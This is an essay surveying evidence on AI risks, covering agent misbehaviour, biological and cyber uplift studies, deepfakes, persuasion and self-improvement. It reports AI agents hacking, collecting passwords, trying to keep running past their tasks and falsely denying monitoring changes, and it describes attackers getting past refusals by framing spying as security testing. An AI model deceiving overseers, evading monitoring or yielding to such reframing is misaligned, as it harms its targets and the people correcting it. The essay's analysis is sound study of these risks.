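It matters which of these explanations is right. An over-persistent agent keeps working at its task after a person would have stopped or asked for help. Developers could reduce that with clearer limits, better training and fewer impossible tasks. A system with a settled aim would pursue it across different tasks, even when that didn't help with the current task, and might have reason to hide the aim from the people trying to correct it. METR has asked companies to investigate what drives serious incidents and how training produced it, preferably with outsiders involved.

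Researchers could start by telling agents that some problems have no solution and that reporting this earns full marks. Over-persistence should then mostly disappear, so if an agent still collected passwords, its behavior would need another explanation. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, and Anthropic has added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release checks.

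They could also change the task. An over-persistent agent should look for whatever its current job needs, so an agent doing a company's accounts would have no reason to look for the details of a hacking test. If agents on unrelated jobs kept seeking the same kind of access, or tried to keep running after they finished, that would be good evidence of a settled aim.

The Hugging Face records fit neither explanation perfectly. The agents that abandoned their own attempts so they could help the others were not simply persisting at their tasks. OpenAI suspects that they were applying teamwork learned in training to situations where it did not belong. But the agents' purposes also changed more easily than deeply settled aims should. A single message could turn a reluctant agent into a participant, and the ordinary ChatGPT setup removed nearly all of the tendency to attack.

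Good behaviour during a test proves little if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers can partly address this by weakening the internal features that become active when a model treats a situation as a test, then checking whether it behaves worse. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with records of its real work.

The false denial that OpenAI reported in October is harder to explain as persistence, because lying about the monitoring would not help to finish a routine job. But the denial may not have been a lie. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added two numbers, with no apparent reason to deceive. To tell whether the agent lied, investigators would need to find out whether its internal state contained the truth when it answered, and whether it would give the same denial if admitting the change carried no penalty.

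## Do they make biological and computer attacks easier?

The other half of the fourth premise is misuse, in which a person who wants to attack uses AI to help. This differs from the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents had no instruction to attack anyone. Skeptics usually argue that a chatbot adds little because criminals already have search engines and textbooks. Researchers can test this argument by experiment, which they can't do for most claims in this debate.

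### What uplift means

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. In 2023 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the answers alarmed their teachers. But the exercise had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether an hour with a search engine would have produced the same answers. A proper study gives one group the internet and a model, gives a similar group only the internet, and has judges score the results without knowing which group produced them.

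Researchers usually state uplift as a ratio, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many attackers could succeed without a model. If a model doubles the success rate, it adds one successful attacker per 1,000 when only one could have succeeded alone, but 100 when 100 could have.

The first two large studies appeared in January 2024. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack over several weeks. Specialists then rated how workable the plans were, and teams with a language model did not score significantly better than the others. OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's statistical test was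 so strict that it could have hidden a real effect.

Both studies are now out of date because they tested models that had no reasoning training and could rarely finish a task that takes a person more than a few minutes.

### The virology test and the new safeguards

The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, produced a result in April 2025 that changed many minds. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. Each one lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. With five statements, someone who guesses is right about 3% of the time.

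*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) recounts a test in which virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but they could not ask colleagues, which a virologist with a real problem would probably do first.

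A month later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. They include programs that watch conversations for dangerous biology and block it, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's own small uplift trials contributed to the decision. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent in July. Both companies acted as a precaution. They said they could no longer rule out that their models could help a beginner make a weapon, but neither said it had shown this.

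Zhang and colleagues then measured uplift on questions like these against a comparison group. They gave people with little or no experience of biological experiments eight sets of difficult problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program, usually did one long task each.

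Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (margin of error 2.6 to 6.9), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people were making the results worse by overruling good answers or asking poor questions. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information, though only 11% of them used Claude Opus 4.

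### The laboratory trial

A would-be attacker has to do more than answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

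The participants, mostly undergraduates, had five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. They received only safety training and, beforehand, four hours of instruction in using a language model. They had to find out for themselves what each task required and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

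The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
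| Grew the cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

This result doesn't prove that models don't help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would have detected it only 36% of the time. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and those who grew cells did so about six days sooner on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main result. It still makes a fourfold uplift like the one on written questions unlikely.

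### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models of the same generation, so the difference must come from the tasks and the people. An expert who writes a test question has already noticed that something is wrong, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details, whereas a beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know that they are dying. Beginners also can't tell when the model is wrong. For the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models placed their first orders sooner than those without, but chose the right items no more often.

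The gap widens further when several tasks must all succeed. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three independent tasks. The chance of completing all three is 6.4%. If a model raises the chance on one task to 60%, a big improvement, the overall chance rises only to 9.6%. In a group of 77, that is about seven people instead of five.

Part of the explanation may be that people used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about cells. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so using them more in the same way would not have been enough. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became surer that a model would have helped.

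### Is hands-on skill the bottleneck?

Many specialists in biological weapons think the main obstacle to making them is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If they are right, a program that outputs text won't remove that obstacle. They often cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s but repeatedly failed to make biological weapons. It turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

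Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey disputed this in a 2025 paper for RAND. They argued that people can put most of this supposedly unspoken knowledge into words, and that people without formal training have done difficult technical work from written sources. One of their cases was the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives in 2011. On this view, a patient AI adviser that can look at photographs may be a fair substitute for a teacher.

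The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. The popularity of YouTube suggests that beginners need to see the work done. But more than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard for the reason the specialists give. Far more of them failed the DNA task, and there the models failed at an intellectual step, working out which pieces fit together. Better models can correct that kind of mistake even if users' manual skills don't improve. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

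The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. So even the nine people who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project on their own. Still, it is a little unsettling that five of them needed only the internet.

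### From assistant to attacker

Computer attacks have none of this trouble with hands. An agent that can write and run programs can carry out every step itself.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments, after getting past its refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude Code did 80–90% of the work against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reported that the hackers broke into only a small number of the targets. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not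 work.

This shows that attackers can automate most of an operation, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have entered without Claude. State hackers broke into companies long before language models existed, so they probably gained labour rather than new abilities. If people do only 10–20% of the work, and their hours were the limit before, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations.

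In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and software maintainers, so that they could fix their programs before attackers had comparable tools.

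The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. It calls the advances made by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 some of the largest it has seen since it began testing in 2023 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the "speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*).

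AISI uses two kinds of test. In the first, a model gets a single problem, such as finding the weakness in a program, with difficulty ranging from amateur to expert level. In the second, it must move through a simulated company network from one machine to the next. One of these networks requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The second kind is a better guide to real attacks, because an intruder who can complete one step but not the next achieves little. However, in the summer of 2026 the simulated networks had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms.

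AISI has since built three networks with stronger protection. In December it reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (AISI, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*). Neither model completed the hardest one. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anthropic controls who can use Mythos 5, but anyone can download Kimi.

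### The defenders' side

A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for a defender. Defenders also have some advantages. They have the source code, they can search it before a program is released, and companies such as Anthropic can give them the strongest models first. Once they fix a flaw and everyone installs the fix, it is gone for good, so there is some hope that easy-to-find flaws will become scarcer.

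Attackers can exploit a flaw in the time between when a programmer writes a repair and when users install it. Many programs are developed in public, so anyone can read a repair as soon as it is written, and the repair shows where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In one case, an attacker could take files from a user's computer if the user visited a website, though the attacker would still have to get people to visit. A delay of days or weeks between writing a repair and shipping it used to be fairly safe, because turning a repair into an attack took scarce expertise, but it is now much less so.

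Defenders can also try to rule out whole classes of flaw in advance. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and another program checks every line of the proof. This used to be so slow that hardly anyone did it. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found.

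Such a proof is much stronger than a clean test result because it covers cases that nobody thought to try, but it covers only the property proved. The proof for one library shows that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a fixed size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of error. Proofs about software also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a caller who claims to be from the IT department. Most software has no proofs, and hospitals and water companies often run old programs that nobody maintains.

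### How long do the defenders have?

When a company restricts a dangerous model, the protection lasts until somebody publishes the weights of an equally good one. Several groups have measured this delay by finding when a closed model first did as well as the best open-weight one.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models have trailed the leading models in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 in reaching the same score. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For hacking, AISI estimated the gap at 4–7 months in July, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* combined many tests and found a slightly longer gap for GLM-5.3.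 AISI's December result implies a gap of four to five months, the time from Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi's weights on 4 November.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Measured in 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | best available, average | since January | 4 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 3 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | July | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | October | 6–7 months |
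| Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 4–5 months |

The differences between the rows are too small to support firm conclusions, since the tests and models differ. Averages also hide a lot of variation. In late July the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on building working attacks from known flaws (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). It scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), a gap that was reassuring for only about three months.

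A steady gap is also limited reassurance, because if closed models keep improving, the models anyone can download will improve at the same pace a few months later, but without the same safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing.

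### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before publishing the weights. It also trained a version with that material left in, which allows a rare measurement of the effect of removing it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's figures for the company's own test of attacking real software flaws.

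| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but five sixths of its improvement over Kimi K3 remained. This is probably because finding a bug to fix it takes most of the skill needed to exploit it, and Moonshot wanted to sell a model that was good at programming. The cuts did little harm to ordinary programming, where the released model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents. AISI's December test, in which Kimi equalled Mythos 5, used the model with the cuts.

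Moonshot's restraint also did little to change what is publicly available, since DeepSeek's model is open-weight too and scored higher. Leaving material out of training may work better in biology, because few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses and training a model for ordinary office work doesn't teach it. But a model that can search the web may still find what its developers left out.

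### How large could the harm be?

The evidence on computer attacks is good enough to expect serious harm, with more theft and spying, and more hospitals and companies locked out of their records. In October 2026 so many critical flaws came to light in widely used software that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) took this as a sign that the risk had begun to materialise, but also that people were working hard to repair things. He had argued a few weeks earlier that if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden change in kind. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had visibly happened in the month or so since its release.

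A month is a short time, and good spies go unnoticed for longer. Lambert admits he is nervous about the prediction, but he is right to distinguish a costly period of repairs from the collapse of public infrastructure. In 2017 the NotPetya attack, which the American and British governments attributed to Russia's military, spread around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage. It stopped ports and factories, but the companies rebuilt their systems within weeks. To cause mass death, a computer attack would probably have to cut off electricity, water or food over a large area for longer than people could manage without them, despite engineers' efforts to restore supplies. Getting through a simulated company network falls far short of that, though such an attack may begin with a similar break-in.

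The evidence that models help with biological attacks is weaker than it is for computer attacks, but a contagious disease spreads by itself, so one success could be enough for a catastrophe. Most biological attacks would not spread this way. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and anthrax does not pass readily from person to person. The FBI concluded that the letters were the work of a scientist at an American army laboratory. Nothing in the laboratory trial suggests that a beginner with a 2025 model could make a pandemic virus.

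Trained biologists who lack one speciality may be better people to study than beginners, however. They already have the laboratory skills, can recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although neither result was conclusive. Neither written tests nor a trial of novices can show how much such biologists would gain in a laboratory today.

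Defence is slower in biology too. A software company can send a fix to a billion machines within days. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months, a record, to go from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and then people had to make and deliver the doses. A few months' head start therefore helps defenders much more against hackers than against a new disease. With a disease, the better chance is to stop the attacker earlier, for instance by having companies that sell made-to-order DNA check what customers order.

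## How much damage can fake images and persuasive text do?

People can also do harm with generated pictures, voices and arguments, which requires no laboratory or hacking skill. In 2023 many people expected the worst of this harm to be political, with so many fakes circulating that voters could no longer tell what was true. Most of the harm measured since then has been more personal, in the form of nonconsensual sexual images and fraud.

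### Sexual images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress the women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 posts that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 involving children. The group did not check whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*.

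People could make such "deepfakes" (realistic fakes produced with AI) long before Grok, but Grok needed only a one-sentence instruction and worked inside a social network where the picture could spread at once. X later restricted the feature to paying subscribers and, in some countries, blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but Euronews (2026) reported that users could still get around the block by rewording their requests.

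The best evidence about victims comes from surveys. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The researchers interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country and scaled up the results. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was 1 in 25. Children can report only the images they know about, so the true number may be higher.

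Video is a newer part of the problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child abuse material, detected 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026). These numbers include only the videos analysts found, but such a large increase probably reflects improvements in video generators.

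### The European ban

The European Union responded by banning "nudification" tools from 2 December 2026. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that companies may not sell or offer a system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) applies the ban to any system built for this purpose, and to a general product, such as a chatbot, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company has no adequate safeguards. Companies may still develop models capable of making the images, since a model that can draw people can probably learn to draw them naked.

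The maximum fine for breaking the EU's ban on AI nudification is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Nine of the ten largest nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cites an analysis commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The one site that had gone offline was under Estonian law.

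One afternoon is too short to test any law, but the detail about Estonia suggests that the ban will work on companies that European authorities can reach. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Pressure on app stores and advertisers may do more than fining a site whose owners nobody can find, but it will do little about open-weight image generators that people run on their own computers.

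### Cloned voices and faces

In early 2024, fraudsters persuaded an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million by holding a video call in which the firm's finance chief and all the other colleagues were deepfakes. More commonly, fraudsters clone someone's voice from a recording on social media, then call a parent or grandparent and play a fake message in which the voice begs for bail money or a ransom.

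The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first in the series to include a section on AI. The bureau received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. In these scams, criminals use chatbots to hold thousands of friendly conversations at once, or they make videos of celebrities recommending a fake fund. Scams that used cloned voices of relatives in distress, which get far more attention, cost victims just over $5 million.

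Losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI were almost $21 billion, so the AI share is about 4%. The real share is probably larger, because many victims don't know they were dealing with a program. The figure also doesn't measure how much AI increased losses, since some of these victims would have lost their money to a human fraudster anyway. There are simple defences against a fake phone call from a relative, such as hanging up and calling the relative back on their usual number, but it is harder to protect people from a fake investment adviser who has been chatting with them for two months.

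### The elections that fakes were supposed to overwhelm

Countries with about half the world's population held elections in 2024. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and warned that AI was amplifying it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tested such fears in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every political use of AI that journalists at Wired had collected during that year's elections.

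Half of the 78 cases were not deceptive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, used a clone of it to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to the deceptive half would have been cheap to make without AI. The most famous American case was a phone message in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that a street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1. A decent impersonator might have charged more, but probably not enough to deter a political consultant.

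The collection could only include fakes that somebody had noticed, so it can't rule out a successful one that went undetected. But *Misinformation reloaded*, a 2023 paper by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, gives a more general reason to expect limited effects. It argues that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. The internet already held far more false stories than anyone could read, and most people saw few of them. The minority who read and share many usually do so because the stories suit what they already believe. If a voter reads fifty political posts a day and two are false, a million extra false posts elsewhere on the internet needn't change that number.

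The 2024 American campaign fits this account. Two of its biggest falsehoods were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was withholding help from hurricane victims. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either. People made AI pictures of cats to go with the first rumour, but it could spread without them because politicians repeated it to an audience ready to believe it.

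Many people who make political content also have reasons to avoid deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), based on interviews in India and Taiwan, found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble and damage their reputation. A foreign intelligence service has less reason to hold back, because it doesn't worry much about its reputation with another country's voters.

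Later elections have not provided clear evidence that deepfakes change results. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Deepfakes were much more common in the American campaign of 2026, and most state laws on them only require campaigns to disclose AI use, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). There is still no good measurement of how those deepfakes affected the results. A fake that swayed half a percent of voters could decide a close race, but its effect would be almost impossible to detect in the returns.

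The 2023 forecast has so far been wrong about elections. But the argument about demand is no reason to worry less about the other harms. A fraudster needs to fool only one person, and a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even if everyone knows it is fake.

### How persuasive are the models?

A deepfake presents false evidence, while a chatbot can also argue and answer objections for as long as the other person continues. The largest test of this is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no such conversation.

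Opinion moved by an average of 9.4 points across conditions, as if everyone who had rated a policy at 45 now rated it at about 54. This is different from 9.4% of people changing sides. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
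| Newer post-training of the same model (GPT-4o) | 3.5 points |
| Sending the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Ten times the computing power | 1.6 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

The last row is surprising because people had worried most about messages tailored to each voter's personality. Messages with more information were more persuasive, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The second row matters for misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which draft would change a person's mind most, and this made an open-weight model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024.

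Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. With every persuasive technique combined, the estimated effect rose to 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The errors don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more convincing. Accuracy apparently fell because the models ran out of true claims when they had to produce dozens of supporting facts in a few minutes.

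A second series of experiments compared the models with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the AI models by about 13. In a separate test, the canvassers increased donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21 pence.

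The models' advantage seems to come from speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. A model held to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The result applies only to typed conversation, because nobody can speak that fast.

When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Reach is an even bigger limit, because participants were paid to sit through a political argument that most voters would avoid. If a campaign got 2% of the electorate into such a conversation and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, average opinion would move by 0.04 points.

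A company like OpenAI has no problem reaching people, because they already consult its chatbot every week, and it could repeat a slant each time they asked about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so users might not notice the slant. No experiment has tested how a year of slightly slanted answers affects someone's views, which now seems a more important question than how well a model does in a single argument.

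The experiments are only loosely relevant to Bostrom's old idea that a confined machine might talk its keepers into releasing it. Shifting a stranger's opinion of a housing policy is much easier than getting an engineer to break a rule and risk being fired.

### Could this add up to a catastrophe?

None of these harms comes close to causing mass death by itself. But the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that many smaller harms can weaken a society until it passes a critical threshold, after which a shock it could once have survived brings it down. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. She argues against the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe is one overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. People usually treat the smaller harms as ethical problems, separate from existential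 risk.

The chain might start with cloned voices becoming so common that people stop trusting phone calls, including real ones from their bank or a hospital. Politicians learn to dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Local newspapers lose their last readers to sites that generate articles at no cost. After a close election, each side has its own videos of ballot fraud, a few of them real, and a third of the country refuses to accept the result. Two years later, a new disease arrives, or hackers cut off electricity to several cities. The government tells people what to do, but too few believe it, so a manageable emergency turns into a collapse. A faction that controls the police and has good surveillance software then takes power permanently.

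Each step is plausible, but the chain depends on all of them, and there is evidence against some. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the second step on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who called a damaging story fake regained some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so people may be quicker to doubt a video now. Simon and Altay argue in *Don't Panic Yet* that alarm about AI and elections could itself reduce people's trust in democracy.

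The main objection is that gradual damage leaves time to adapt. A society can respond to many small frauds by changing how its banks confirm payments, but it can't learn from a sudden disaster that destroys it. The EU's ban took effect less than a year after the Grok episode, and the EU has required labels on deepfakes since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

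Whether this is enough depends on how fast society repairs the damage compared with how fast new damage is added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fakes and fraud add 10 units of damage a year and that one society repairs a quarter of its existing damage each year. Its total levels off at 40 units, because a quarter of 40 is 10. A society that repairs only a tenth each year levels off at 100. If a society fails when its total reaches 60, the first never fails and the second eventually does, although both suffer the same amount of new damage each year.

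Society could adapt more slowly if the damage falls on the institutions it needs to respond. A country needs courts, a working press and elections whose results people accept to deal with almost any problem, and under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis these gradually weaken. Fraud and sexual deepfakes mostly leave them intact, and the victims are visible enough to make politicians act. A slow loss of trust is harder to see, and there is no obvious moment to respond to it. So far, though, elections have held up better than people feared, and most of the persuasive effect measured in experiments faded within months.

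Even a society that passed the threshold might recover, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. The accumulative route would therefore end in an existential catastrophe only if something made the collapse permanent, such as a regime that AI surveillance keeps in power or AI systems that nobody can switch off. More plausibly, fakes and propaganda would make some other disaster worse, for instance by leaving a government unable to persuade people that a pandemic is real.

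## Are the models speeding up the making of their successors?

If an old argument about AI is right, society may not have time to adapt to gradual damage. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

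The modern version of the argument requires only software that is good at AI research, which consists largely of writing code and running experiments. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automating this work produces many years of progress in months.

### When feedback becomes an explosion

Software that helps to improve itself doesn't necessarily improve faster and faster, because the easy improvements come first. A simple model sets these two effects against each other. Let *A* be the ability of the software, measured by how much research it can do on a given set of chips:

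growth rate of *A* = *k* × effort^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Here *k* is a constant, *λ* is the return on research effort, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes *k* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*). Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the last. In the table, *β* is set to 1 and the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

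| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling time, relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.23 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 6.5 years |
| All ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 30 years |

In both columns the software does all its own research, but progress speeds up in the first and slows in the second. *λ* could exceed 1 if better software supplied both more researchers and more capable ones. The first column, taken literally, leads to infinite ability after 7.7 years, so the model must break down before then.

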